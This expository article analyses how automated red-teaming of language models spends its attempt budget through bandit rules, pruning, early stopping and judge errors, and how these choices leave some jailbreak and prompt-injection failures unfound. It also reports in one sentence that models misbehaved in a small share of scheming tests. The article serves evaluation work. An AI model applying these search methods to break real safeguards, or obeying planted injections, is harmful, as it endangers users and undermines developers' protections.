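# How the allocation of search budget decides which failures automated red-teaming misses

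## What is automated red-teaming, and what does its budget buy?

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it under controlled conditions to learn how it fails. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, defines it as simulating malicious scenarios to identify vulnerabilities and test robustness. For example, a chatbot may answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse (a jailbreak), or an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as email and a browser, may obey instructions that a stranger planted in a web page (a prompt injection). Automated red-teaming uses software, usually another language model, to write the tests that people write in manual red-teaming.

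Lin and colleagues treat automated red-teaming as a search through the space of possible prompts. That space is too large to exhaust, so any search has to give some lines of attack more tries, drop others, and stop at some point. Those choices affect which failures it finds.

The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used one language model to write half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%, as failures. Most current systems keep this setup and use earlier results to choose later tests, as some of the 2022 variants did.

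### The loop

The *target* is the AI system under test. The *attacker* is the program or model that writes the tests, and the *judge* is the model, classifier or program that decides whether the target failed. An *attempt* is one test run against the target. Budgets are in attempts unless another unit is given.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a recent version of the loop. Its system attacks agents by prompt injection, one scenario at a time, where a scenario pairs a user's task with a harmful goal. The attacker writes a short line of text to hide in something the agent will read. If the line is unusable, the program discards it without running the agent. Otherwise the agent runs once on the task, and the benchmark's own checking program tests whether the harmful action took place. By default the loop ends at the first success or when the scenario reaches its cap. In the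 refinement phase, another model reads the transcript of a failed attempt and diagnoses what went wrong to guide the next rewrite.

A failure rate depends on the judge, the target and the attacker. Lin and colleagues point out that some studies score a reply by looking for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry". Others use a language model as the judge, so two published success rates may not measure the same thing. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) defines a setting as a scenario, a model and a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). Changing any of these makes a different target, so the target needs an exact description. Google DeepMind's *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the researchers used a red-teaming auditor.

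### What one attempt costs

Each attempt uses compute to run the target, write the attack and judge the result. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, Damianakis and Psounis converted the tokens generated per attempt into computing time. Their own system, AutoPI, used about 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt. PIMiner, a rival whose attacker writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt, used about 14.4. At equal total compute, AutoPI could therefore make up to 529 attempts per scenario and PIMiner about 32. More attempts are not automatically better, though. PIMiner broke 31.9% of the scenarios with its first attempt, compared with 10.4% for the stock injection that AutoPI tries first.

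Choosing which attack to try next can use more tokens than running it. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model ranked 30 known attacks for each harmful query. In the variant that also learned from earlier queries, with GPT-5.2 as the target, the ranking used about 11,900 tokens per query and the attacks used about 2,400, although nearly 90% of the ranking model's input came from a cache.

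### Success rate and coverage

*Attack success rate* (ASR) has two common meanings. It is either the share of attempts that produce a failure, or the share of scenarios in which at least one of a stated number of attempts does. Anthropic gives both in its 2026 system card for the model Claude Sonnet 5, from a test with 129 browser scenarios and ten attempts in each. Without added safeguards, and with extended thinking switched on, the model failed in 0.93% of attempts and in 9 scenarios. With thinking off it failed in 1.01% of attempts but in only 7 scenarios. The two measures put the two configurations in opposite order. (The numbers are tiny, about 12 and 13 successful attempts out of 1,290, so neither order means much.)

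Neither version of ASR measures how many different kinds of failure the search found. An evaluator who wants to measure that needs a *partition*, a division of failures or strategies into kinds. A *strategy* is a general way of constructing a test, and the same strategy can be worded in many ways. A *failure mode* is a group of failures that count as one kind under the stated partition. *Coverage* is the share of kinds in the partition for which the search found at least one failure.

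Coverage depends heavily on the choice of partition. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections into 6 classes, which split into 34 techniques and then 132 sub-techniques. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, their broadest search succeeded in all 6 classes, 31 of the techniques and 78 of the sub-techniques, so its coverage is 100% by class, 91% by technique or 59% by sub-technique. The search also tried sub-techniques that never worked, which are *tested cells* and don't add to coverage.

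### Where the budget goes

An *allocation rule* decides where the next attempt goes. *Exploitation* uses attempts on what has already worked, and *exploration* uses them on what the search has barely tried. *Pruning* permanently drops a candidate or branch because of an intermediate score. *Early stopping* ends a search before it has used its full budget, often at the first success. A single system may use several of these at once because it divides its budget at four levels.

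The top level is the list of harms or scenarios. Each one usually gets an equal quota fixed in advance, and a harm left off the list gets no attempts of its own. Anthropic's browser test gave every scenario ten attempts. Its broader behavioural audit ran about 2,900 sessions from a largely handwritten list of about 1,450 scenario descriptions, or roughly two for each. When searches can stop early, scenarios with equal caps use different numbers of attempts. The broadest AutoPI search allowed 529 attempts per scenario and used about 323 on average, with the most used on scenarios where no attack succeeded.

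Within a scenario, the budget is divided among strategies. One common rule is to try them in order of past success. Another is to update the order as results arrive. The competition entry in *RedTWIZ* (2025) could do this with bandit algorithms, which use a formula to balance repeating what has worked against trying other strategies, or it could cycle through its strategies evenly. AutoPI uses a sweep, which tries every strategy once before refining any. The budget at this level can be very small. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* allowed five attempts per query, so at least 25 of the 30 attacks went untried on each query.

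Once a strategy has produced a test, the search can rewrite it. Here a cap usually governs, sometimes behind a threshold.

- AutoPI allows three rewrites of each unsuccessful line, which is where its 529 comes from: one opening attempt plus 132 sub-techniques at four attempts apiece.
- *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) sets a maximum number of strategies and a maximum number of conversational turns within each.
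- In *TreeTeaming* (2026), a search for failures in models that read images, a strategy has to score above a threshold to earn its refinement budget, and a fixed floor cuts off the weakest.
- The framework in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) moves to heavier attacks only after the target refuses a lighter one, and stops probing for a type of finding as soon as it has confirmed one instance.

There is good reason to use queries for rewriting earlier attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared independent tries with a sequence in which the attacker could see earlier results, using the same attacker model and the same number of queries to the target. The sequence broke more of the test instances, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

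The lowest level consists of repeated runs of the same unchanged test. Language models usually draw their replies at random, so a test can fail on one run and work on the next. Testers usually run each test a small, fixed number of times, often just once. AutoPI runs each line once, while AutoDojo, another of the competing methods in that comparison, replays its final injection five times. If a test works 5% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of making it look harmless.

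### A toy target with four failure modes

Suppose a target has exactly four failure modes, A to D, and each attempt triggers at most one of them. The *proposal distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the attacker generates different tests at a given moment. If this distribution stays fixed and the attempts are independent, the probability of triggering a given mode at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a single attempt triggers it.

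| Failure mode | Chance per attempt | Expected hits in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one hit in 1,000 | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 100 | almost 100% | 29 |
| B | 0.02 | 20 | almost 100% | 149 |
| C | 0.002 | 2 | 86.5% | 1,497 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 29,956 |

With 1,000 attempts, the most likely outcome, at about 78%, is that the search finds A, B and C but misses D. It would record around 122 failures, about 100 of them instances of A, giving an attempt-level ASR of about 12% and a coverage of three in four. The search would need nearly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding D. That is about 5 GPU-hours at AutoPI's GPU time per attempt and about 120 at PIMiner's.

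After such a run, the *missing mass*, the probability that the next attempt shows a failure mode not yet seen, is only 0.0001, even though a quarter of the partition remains unfound. In the toy case one can read the missing mass off the table, but a real evaluator has to estimate it from the record. Software testers face the same problem in fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of generated inputs).

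The table holds only while the proposal distribution stays fixed. If early successes on A lead the search to make more attempts on A, the measured ASR rises even though the target has not changed. *Adaptive bias* is the error in a statistical estimate caused by earlier results changing what the search samples later.

Real targets are also less uniform than this one. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking on succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, ten independent attempts at each would have broken about 98% of them. The actual attempts broke 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63%, which suggests that successes were concentrated in the weaker ones.

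The toy example specifies how easily each mode is triggered but not how severe it is. A might be a rude reply and D an unauthorised bank transfer, or the reverse. Evaluators grade severity separately. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 47 validated vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, 21 of them rated high-severity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which does not rule out less severe ones. D's 0.0001 is also not the chance that an ordinary user will encounter it, since users do not draw their messages from the attacker's proposal distribution.

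### Three reasons a failure stays unfound

D may be missing simply because it is rare under the proposal distribution. More attempts would help, and one can calculate how many are needed. An attacker that generates the right kind of test more often would also help.

A second possibility is that the allocation rule moved the budget away from the strategies that could trigger it. Suppose one strategy keeps producing A in the first 100 attempts, so the search puts the other 900 into that strategy, which can trigger only A. The chance of finding D then stays at about 1%, and the chance of finding C at about 18%, however long the search continues.

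*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* reports a case in which a fixed attack order missed failures. The order ranked 30 attacks by past success and allowed five attempts per query, so it never reached the seventh attack. Adding LlamaGuard, a filter that detects harmful content, to GPT-5.2 made the seventh attack the most effective and pushed the former leader out of the top ten. The fixed order broke 77% of queries without the filter and 19% with it. Much of that fall presumably reflects real protection, but a scheduler that combined a language model's ranking with results from earlier queries broke 34.6% on the same filtered target. Part of the apparent robustness therefore came from the order of the tests.

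Finally, the attacker may have been unable to write the test at all, in which case the probability is zero and no budget is large enough. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, searched only a fixed pool of inputs and, in one version, small word replacements within it. Language-model attackers have similar limits that are harder to see. Perez and colleagues sampled each word fragment only from the most probable candidates, which together made up 95% of the probability at that step, so their attacker could not write a test that needed a fragment outside that group. An attacker's refusals have a similar effect. On IPI Arena, a second benchmark, the attacker in the broadest AutoPI search returned no usable line for 24% of the sweep because it declined some of the harmful goals. Damianakis and Psounis report that an unbroken scenario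 there received an average of 378 runs of the target, out of the 529 the plan allowed.

All of this assumes that the judge recognises a failure when one occurs. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier can miss whole failure modes. They suggested lowering its threshold for flagging a failure, though this also produces more false alarms.

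## Why does a search that maximises successes neglect weak strategies?

An allocation rule that sends more attempts to whatever has worked so far addresses the *multi-armed bandit* problem, which statisticians have studied since the 1930s. The name comes from slot machines. A player faces several machines, or "arms", each with an unknown chance of paying out, and uses the results of earlier plays to choose the next machine. In red-teaming, an arm is a strategy, a play is an attempt, and a payout is a failure of the target. Bandit theory quantifies how rarely a good player tries a poor machine.

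### Regret, UCB and Thompson sampling

Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, describe the usual aim as collecting as many successes as possible in a fixed number of attempts, T. *Regret* is the shortfall compared with a player who knew the best arm from the start and used nothing else:

R(T) = μ\*·T − (expected number of successes in T attempts)

Here μ\* is the success rate of the best strategy. Each attempt on a weaker strategy increases the regret by the difference between μ\* and that strategy's success rate, so keeping regret low means making few attempts on weaker strategies. Regret does not depend on whether an attempt finds a new kind of failure.

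An obvious rule is to keep using the strategy with the best record. But a good strategy may start with a run of bad luck, and then this rule may never return to it. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules add a bonus for uncertainty. The version called UCB1 computes, for every strategy,

p̂ + √(2 ln t / n)

and tries the strategy with the highest total. Here p̂ is the strategy's observed success rate, n is the number of attempts on it so far, and t is the number of attempts on all strategies together. The bonus shrinks each time the strategy gets an attempt and grows very slowly while it waits, so a neglected strategy does come back, at longer and longer intervals.

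*Thompson sampling* uses chance instead of a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution for each strategy's true success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and tries the strategy with the highest draw. If a strategy starts with a uniform distribution and then fails 20 times in a row, the chance that its next draw exceeds 0.30 is 0.7²¹, about 1 in 1,800. If another strategy reliably works 30% of the time, the first will rarely be tried again.

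A cruder rule, *ε-greedy*, picks a random strategy with a small probability ε and otherwise uses the one with the best record.

### How many attempts a weak strategy gets

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on the number of attempts that a weaker strategy receives. It applies to any rule that keeps regret low whatever the true success rates are. As T grows, such a rule must on average try a weaker strategy at least about

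ln T / KL(p_weak, p_best)

times. The best rules come down to this figure. Kaufmann and Garivier list Thompson sampling among them, along with kl-UCB, a UCB rule with a more exact bonus. For attempts that either succeed or fail, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) defines the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* in the denominator as

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

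This is the average evidence that one attempt on a strategy with success rate p gives against the hypothesis that its rate is q.

The proof compares two targets that are identical except that the "weak" strategy works slightly better on the second than the best strategy does on the first. A rule that does well on both has to tell them apart, and only attempts with the weak strategy provide evidence for this. To keep the chance of a mistake to roughly 1/T, the rule needs about ln T units of evidence, and each attempt supplies KL units. Further attempts with the weak strategy only add regret.

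Suppose one strategy succeeds in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and the budget is 10,000 attempts. The weak strategy gets about ln(10,000) / KL(0.02, 0.30) ≈ 9.21 / 0.276 ≈ 33 attempts. The chance that all 33 fail is 0.98³³, or about 51%. An even split would give the weak strategy 5,000 attempts and about 100 successes.

| Rule | Attempts on the weak strategy | Expected successes from it | Chance of none | Expected successes from both |
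|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai–Robbins figure | 33 | 0.7 | 51% | 2,991 |
| UCB with a smaller bonus | 59 | 1.2 | 30% | 2,983 |
| UCB1 | 235 | 4.7 | 0.9% | 2,934 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 500 | 10 | almost 0 | 2,860 |
| Even split | 5,000 | 100 | almost 0 | 1,600 |

The UCB1 figure comes from *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (2022), which proves that the number of attempts on a weaker strategy, divided by ln T, approaches 2/Δ² as T grows. Δ is the gap between the success rates, which is 0.28 here. Kaufmann and Garivier call UCB1's original bonus too conservative, and the smaller bonus they recommend gives the weaker strategy 59 attempts.

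Measured by regret, UCB1 wastes about 200 attempts compared with an optimal rule. Those attempts reduce the number of successes by about 57 out of nearly 3,000, but they also cut the chance of missing the weak strategy's failures from about half to under 1%. Lowering a bandit algorithm's regret can therefore make its coverage worse.

A bigger budget helps little. With a million attempts instead of 10,000, the Lai–Robbins figure rises from 33 to 50, and the chance of seeing no successes is still 36%. A 2% strategy, like mode B in the toy example, needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. By the formula, an optimal rule would give it that many only with a total budget of around 7 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

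Rarer failures are easier to miss because the strategies that produce them get fewer attempts and each attempt is less likely to work. With the best strategy still at 30% and T at 10,000, a strategy that works 25% of the time gets about 1,500 attempts. One that works 10% of the time gets 79, one that works 0.2% of the time gets 27, and one that never works gets 26. The strategy that works 0.2% of the time has a 95% chance of no success in its 27 attempts, so its record usually looks the same as that of a strategy that cannot work.

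Guaranteeing each strategy a minimum number of attempts sacrifices few successes if there are few strategies. Reserving 149 attempts for the 2% strategy would lose about 42 successes out of 3,000. But reserving 149 for each of AutoPI's 132 sub-techniques would take 19,668 attempts, nearly twice the budget in this example.

These figures are approximate because the table treats the number of attempts as fixed, whereas a real rule adjusts it according to the results. Under kl-UCB, a strategy with no successes gets only about 26 attempts, so the chance that the 2% strategy produces no successes is nearer 60% than 51%. UCB1 would probably make closer to 180 attempts than 235, because at T = 10,000 the leading strategy still has a bonus of about 0.04, which the limiting formula leaves out. Even with 180 attempts, the chance of seeing no successes is less than 3%.

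The theory describes very long runs. Kaufmann and Garivier warn against assuming that the Lai–Robbins bound holds at every budget, since regret in experiments is often well below it. In simulations, *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) found that the Lai–Robbins formula matched expected regret only when the gap between arms was large. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) gives an upper bound for finite budgets, in which the first correction grows as (ln T)^(2/3). At T = 10,000, (ln T)^(2/3) is 4.4 and ln T is 9.2, so the correction may not be small.

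### Most successes, best strategy or most kinds of failure

Maximising successes makes sense if, for example, a developer wants many failures to train on. A red team that only wants to know which strategy works best has a different problem, called *best-arm identification*. Unsuccessful attempts don't matter in that case, as long as the test soon gives a confident answer.

Kaufmann and Garivier show that every strategy must then receive a fixed, non-zero share of the attempts. For the two strategies above, their formula gives the weak one about 58% of attempts, but the test ends quickly, which limits the gain in coverage. The theoretical minimum for 95% confidence is about 30 attempts in total, 18 of them on the weak strategy, and there is a 70% chance that none of those 18 succeeds. With more strategies, the extra attempts go mainly to those with success rates close to the best one's.

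A search for as many different failures as possible needs a measure of progress other than the number of successes, because another instance of a known failure mode adds nothing, however reliably a strategy produces it. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) describes this problem in electricity networks. An operator may have more than 100,000 possible incidents to check and only minutes to simulate them, and very few of the incidents are dangerous. The operator can draw likely candidates in several ways, but each tends to point to only a few of the dangerous incidents.

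### Good-UCB

Their algorithm, Good-UCB, replaces the success rate in UCB with an estimate of how much a strategy has left to find. In red-teaming terms it works like this:

1. Try every strategy once.
2. For each strategy, count the failure modes that have appeared exactly once in the whole record and came from that strategy. Divide by the number of attempts on the strategy. This is a Good–Turing estimate of the strategy's own missing mass.
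3. Add a confidence bonus, C√(ln(4t)/n), where C is a constant that the user sets.
4. Spend the next attempt on the strategy with the highest total, then update the counts and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the strong strategy has had 900 attempts and produced 270 failures, all of the same mode. The weak one has had 100 attempts and produced two failures, each of a different mode. UCB1's totals are 0.42 for the strong strategy and 0.39 for the weak one, so it continues with the strong one. Good-UCB's missing-mass estimates are 0 for the strong strategy and 0.02 for the weak one. With C = 0.5, the value in one of the paper's simulations, its totals are 0.05 and 0.16, so it gives the next attempt to the weak strategy. If later attempts only repeat the weak strategy's two known modes, its estimate also drops to zero.

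This depends on how failures are partitioned into kinds. If every differently worded failure counts as a new kind, each kind has appeared exactly once. The estimate then equals the ordinary success rate, so Good-UCB reduces to a UCB rule that maximises successes.

The algorithm runs without any assumptions about how the strategies' discoveries overlap, but the proofs need some. Each strategy must draw its tests independently from a fixed distribution, and no two strategies may be able to find the same failure mode. Under these conditions Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with K strategies and t attempts, Good-UCB's expected number of discoveries falls short of an ideal searcher's by at most

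17√(Kt ln t) + 20√(Kt) + K + K ln(t/K)

The ideal searcher, or *oracle*, knows every strategy's missing mass at each step. For two strategies and 10,000 attempts, the bound on how many fewer failures a search finds than the oracle is about 10,100. That is more than the number of attempts, so the bound guarantees nothing at that scale. Bubeck and colleagues are also dissatisfied with it because it grows with the number of attempts, while the real shortfall stays bounded because a failure missed through a poor choice can still be found later.

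Their main theorem therefore bounds the waiting time, which is the number of attempts until every strategy's missing mass is below some level λ. With high probability, Good-UCB's waiting time is at most the time an oracle needs to reach a slightly lower level, plus an extra term. For two strategies and λ = 1%, that term exceeds ten million attempts, so this guarantee is not much use to a red team either.

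The clearest result also assumes that every strategy draws from the same number of items, N, and draws each with equal probability. As N grows, Good-UCB's waiting time divided by N approaches the same limit as the oracle's. The paper gives a formula for this limit and one for an even split. In its seven-strategy simulation, the share of draws that are dangerous halves from each strategy to the next, from 51.2% down to 0.8%. For λ = 0.8%, the formulas give about 14.6N attempts for Good-UCB and 29.1N for the even split, so the even split takes only about twice as long even though it ignores all results. The two would take equally long if every strategy had the same number of failures to find.

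Red-teaming breaks some of these assumptions. Different strategies often trigger the same failure, and an attacker that learns from earlier results doesn't draw from a fixed distribution. Overlap makes even the oracle slightly suboptimal. In a small counterexample from the paper, it finds 1.40 items on average, while a better plan finds 1.44. Good-UCB still beat the even split in a simulated search for prime numbers, where the strategies overlapped and drew some numbers far more often than others. That result is encouraging, but the simulation is very different from a test on a language model.

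### Why a dropped strategy looks weaker than it is

Choosing strategies adaptively can also lower their recorded success rates. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian et al., 2017) proves that under common bandit rules, the recorded success rate of every arm (here, a strategy) is on average at or below its true rate. The proof requires that a better record never makes the rule less likely to choose an arm, and that when the rule doesn't choose an arm, that arm's results don't affect which other arm it picks. UCB, greedy, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling rules meet both conditions.

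The search neglects weak strategies because it corrects for early good luck more than for early bad luck. A strategy that starts with lucky successes gets more attempts, which move its recorded success rate towards its true rate. If a strategy starts with unlucky failures, it gets few further attempts, so its recorded rate stays low.

Nie and colleagues work through a case with two arms and three attempts. The rule tries each arm once, then gives the third attempt to the arm with the better result, or to the first arm if they tie. If the first arm succeeds 30% of the time and the second 2%, their formulas give average recorded rates of 29.8% and 1.3%. After only three attempts, the weak strategy's average recorded rate is already about a third below its true rate.

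Their simplest remedy is to draw a second, independent sample at each step and use only the second samples for the estimate. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate. They also propose a statistical correction that accounts for the selection rule. In simulated runs of 8 to 40 draws, it left between 1.6% and 18% of the original bias. The correction requires the searcher to add random noise to the selection rule during the run, so it can't fix estimates from an old log. For a red team, the easiest option is probably to run a fixed number of fresh attempts on every strategy after the search ends.

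The downward bias applies to a strategy chosen in advance and a run of fixed length. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that stopping at a success, or picking the best-looking strategy afterwards, pushes the estimate upwards. By their formula, if a tester repeats a strategy that works 2% of the time until it first succeeds, then estimates its success rate as one divided by the number of attempts, the estimate averages 8%. A report on an adaptive search may therefore understate the success rates of the strategies the search dropped and overstate that of the strategy it presents as the most effective.

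### What bandits do in red-team planners

*RedTWIZ* tested four planners on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with seven strategies. Each planner began with 200 attempts spread evenly and then allocated 200 more. The baseline, round-robin, cycled through the strategies. The table shows where the second 200 attempts went.

| Strategy | Round-robin successes | ε-greedy attempts | UCB attempts | Thompson attempts |
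|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility Coding Exploit | 16 of 29 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Security Events Exploit | 23 of 29 | 9 | 35 | 22 |
| Code Completion | 24 of 28 | 147 | 57 | 121 |
| Code Translation | 27 of 29 | 11 | 28 | 2 |
| RedTreez | 25 of 28 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Red-DAT | 24 of 29 | 7 | 36 | 27 |
| MRT-Ferret | 25 of 28 | 10 | 27 | 28 |

Thompson sampling made no attempts with RedTreez and two with Code Translation, yet both were among the most successful strategies in the round-robin run, so the strategies it neglected were not necessarily weak. With 28 or 29 attempts per strategy, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so chance could easily determine the order of the top few. Concentrating attempts on fewer strategies also raised the overall success rate only slightly here. The three adaptive planners succeeded in 84–85% of attempts, compared with round-robin's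 78% by the paper's total or 82% by the sum of its counts for each strategy.

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a harder target, adaptation raised the success rate much more. Round-robin succeeded in 29% of attempts, ε-greedy in 57%, UCB in 65.5% and Thompson sampling in 70.5%.

The team chose UCB for the competition partly because it spread its attempts more widely. Its version used a large exploration bonus. If the count includes the first 200 attempts, a strategy that received 29 of them starts the second stage with a bonus of about 0.85, compared with 1 for a perfect success rate. The large bonus and the short run contributed as much to the spread as UCB itself.

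The team preferred ε-greedy for choosing which category of harm to pursue, because UCB split attempts almost evenly and so did little to favour the most successful categories. Compared with round-robin, ε-greedy raised the overall success rate from 84% to 87.5%. The share of attempts on "worms" rose from 10.3% to 24.2%, and the share on "network attacks" fell from 9.5% to 2.4%.

Even UCB concentrated its attempts in the competition itself. In the second tournament, the planner had 200 attempts against each of five defending models, again with seven strategies. Of the 35 pairs of strategy and defender, 13 received no attempts and another four received between two and five. A probing stage came first, so the team may already have tried the 13 pairs that received none. Red-DAT received no attempts against two defenders but succeeded in two-thirds of its 48 attempts against another.

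In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) aim more openly for concentration. They train ten small add-on modules for a language model, each writing tests in one style, and a bandit rule chooses among them by how unsafe the target's replies are. The stated objective is low regret. Ziakas and colleagues expect that, with the large budgets of real campaigns, the rule would approach the performance of the single best module.

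A diversity score measured how evenly the search used the ten styles, with 1 meaning perfectly even use. Against Llama 3.1 8B, switching from random choice to ε-greedy lowered this score from 0.98 to 0.67 and raised the single-attempt success rate from 55.8% to 58.7%. The results table marks the lower diversity score as the better one.

Some exploration still helps when a harmful request counts as broken if any of ten attempts succeeds. On GPT-4o, UCB had a lower success rate than ε-greedy with a single attempt (29.8% compared with 36.6%) but a higher one with ten attempts (93.3% compared with 85.6%).

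Ziakas and colleagues also propose diagnosing a target's weaknesses from how attempts are distributed across styles. Their data give some reason to doubt this, since the most-used style was the same under ε-greedy and UCB for only one of four targets. On GPT-3.5-turbo, 71.3% of attempts under ε-greedy used uncommon dialects and 5.7% used historical scenarios, compared with 10.3% and 34.7% under UCB. On GPT-4o, slang received 45.8% of attempts under ε-greedy and 7.3% under UCB.

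## What do pruning and early stopping discard?

A search that prunes never returns to a candidate that scored badly at first, whereas a UCB rule can. Early stopping similarly leaves out everything the search had not yet tried. The coverage lost depends on how reliable the scores are and on the order of the attempts.

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, built a search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). It works on one harmful request at a time and repeats four steps:

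1. The attacker writes four variations of every prompt still in play, after reading that prompt's history.
2. The judge reads the new prompts and deletes any that no longer ask for what the original request asked for.
3. Each remaining prompt goes to the target once, and the judge scores the reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a success and ends the search.
4. If more than ten prompts remain, the program keeps the ten with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

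The search stops after ten rounds if it has not succeeded. If step 2 never deletes anything, the first round uses 4 attempts, the second uses 16, and each later round uses 40, for a total of 340. From the third round on, the search discards 30 of every 40 prompts.

Mehrotra and colleagues switched off parts of the search to see what each contributed, using 50 harmful requests and GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full search succeeded on 84% of the requests and averaged 22.5 attempts. Without the off-topic filter in step 2, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 attempts. With one variation per prompt instead of four, it succeeded on only 48%, even though each request got 40 separate runs to make up for the fewer attempts.

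The experiment behind these figures removed only the off-topic filter and kept the cut by score, so the figures are weak evidence that pruning as a whole loses nothing or even helps. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the score cut explains the lower success rate without the filter, since off-topic prompts could fill all ten places and push out every on-topic prompt. The experiment also counted broken requests rather than kinds of failure. Each search ends at its first success, so it can record at most one failure per request.

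An appendix comes closer to testing the score cut, using a judge that gave only a pass or a fail. Every prompt still in the search had failed, so all of them tied, and TAP breaks ties arbitrarily. The success rate was 86%, with 23.4 attempts on average. Ranking the failed prompts therefore added nothing measurable on this target. One likely reason is that many searches ended before the ranking mattered, because the first two rounds alone allow 20 attempts.

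### Successive halving

Successive halving prunes on a fixed timetable. It divides the budget equally between rounds, splits each round's share evenly among the remaining candidates, and drops the worse half at the end of the round. With eight strategies and 240 attempts, it runs like this:

| Round | Strategies left | Attempts on each | Running total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
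| 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 70 |

Suppose one of the four strategies that drop out in round 1 works 2% of the time. Its ten attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one success. An even split would have given it 30 attempts and a 45% chance.

Successive halving suits best-arm identification, where losing the other arms does no harm. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to choosing the settings of machine-learning models. A model's error changes during training, so its early score can mislead. They assume only that each arm's score eventually settles, at an unknown speed, so no finite run can rule out that a discarded arm would have been the best. They prove that successive halving finds the best arm if the budget is large enough, but the budget needed depends on those unknown speeds.

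A red-team strategy that needs many rewrites before its first success is like an arm whose scores settle slowly. The proof also requires that an arm's scores not depend on what the algorithm tried earlier, and this condition fails when an attacker applies lessons from one strategy to the next. *Hyperband* (2016) runs successive halving several times and gives a budget large enough to find an arm among the best few per cent, but it still guarantees only one such arm.

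### How the bias compounds

Suppose a search starts with equal numbers of paths to two failure modes. Paths to the first survive each round of pruning with probability 0.9, while paths to the second get poor intermediate scores and survive with probability 0.3. After three rounds, 72.9% (0.9³) of the first group and 2.7% (0.3³) of the second remain, a ratio of 27 to 1. If the surviving paths branch, both groups grow by the same factor, so the expected ratio stays the same.

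The ratio triples with every round. TAP can apply its score cut up to eight times before the last round of attempts, and eight rounds at these rates would give a ratio of 6,561 to 1.

A search could compensate by starting with more paths. If paths survive independently, three paths to the first mode give a better than 95% chance that at least one survives three rounds. The second mode needs 110 paths to pass 95%. With only ten, there is a 76% chance that none survives.

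The independence assumption is too favorable to a search like TAP, because its candidates compete for ten places. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026), which covers searches over lines of reasoning written by language models, calls this beam pruning. An alternative keeps a fixed number of children for each parent, so one productive branch cannot take every place. Another keeps every candidate that passes a threshold. This preserves several promising branches but doesn't limit their number, and it may prune nothing if the scores are badly calibrated.

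In *TreeTeaming*, the success rate required to refine a strategy starts at 40% and falls as the search generates more strategies, but never below 10%. The search tests each strategy on 50 questions, so it never refines one that succeeds on only four (8%), though that strategy stays in the tree for the final evaluation.

The best starting bar varied with the target. A bar of 20% made the search refine mediocre strategies and cut short its exploration of better ones. On Gemma-3-27B, a bar of 40% gave a 92.0% success rate and a bar of 80% gave 89.6%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, which *TreeTeaming* describes as the safest model in its set, a bar of 60% worked best, with a success rate of 79.2%. A bar of 40% gave 78.0%, a difference of only six questions out of 500.

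### Wrong scores and missing scores

The 0.9 and 0.3 might reflect how promising the paths really are. They might also come from a judge that is better at recognising one kind of failure than the other.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for a judge's effect on a measured success rate:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

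Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attempts that the judge marks as successful, and FPR is the share of unsuccessful attempts that it marks as successful. In the paper's example, attacks on two targets have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates average 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each target. The same arithmetic applies to two branches of one search, so a threshold of 50% would tend to keep one branch and drop another that is equally good.

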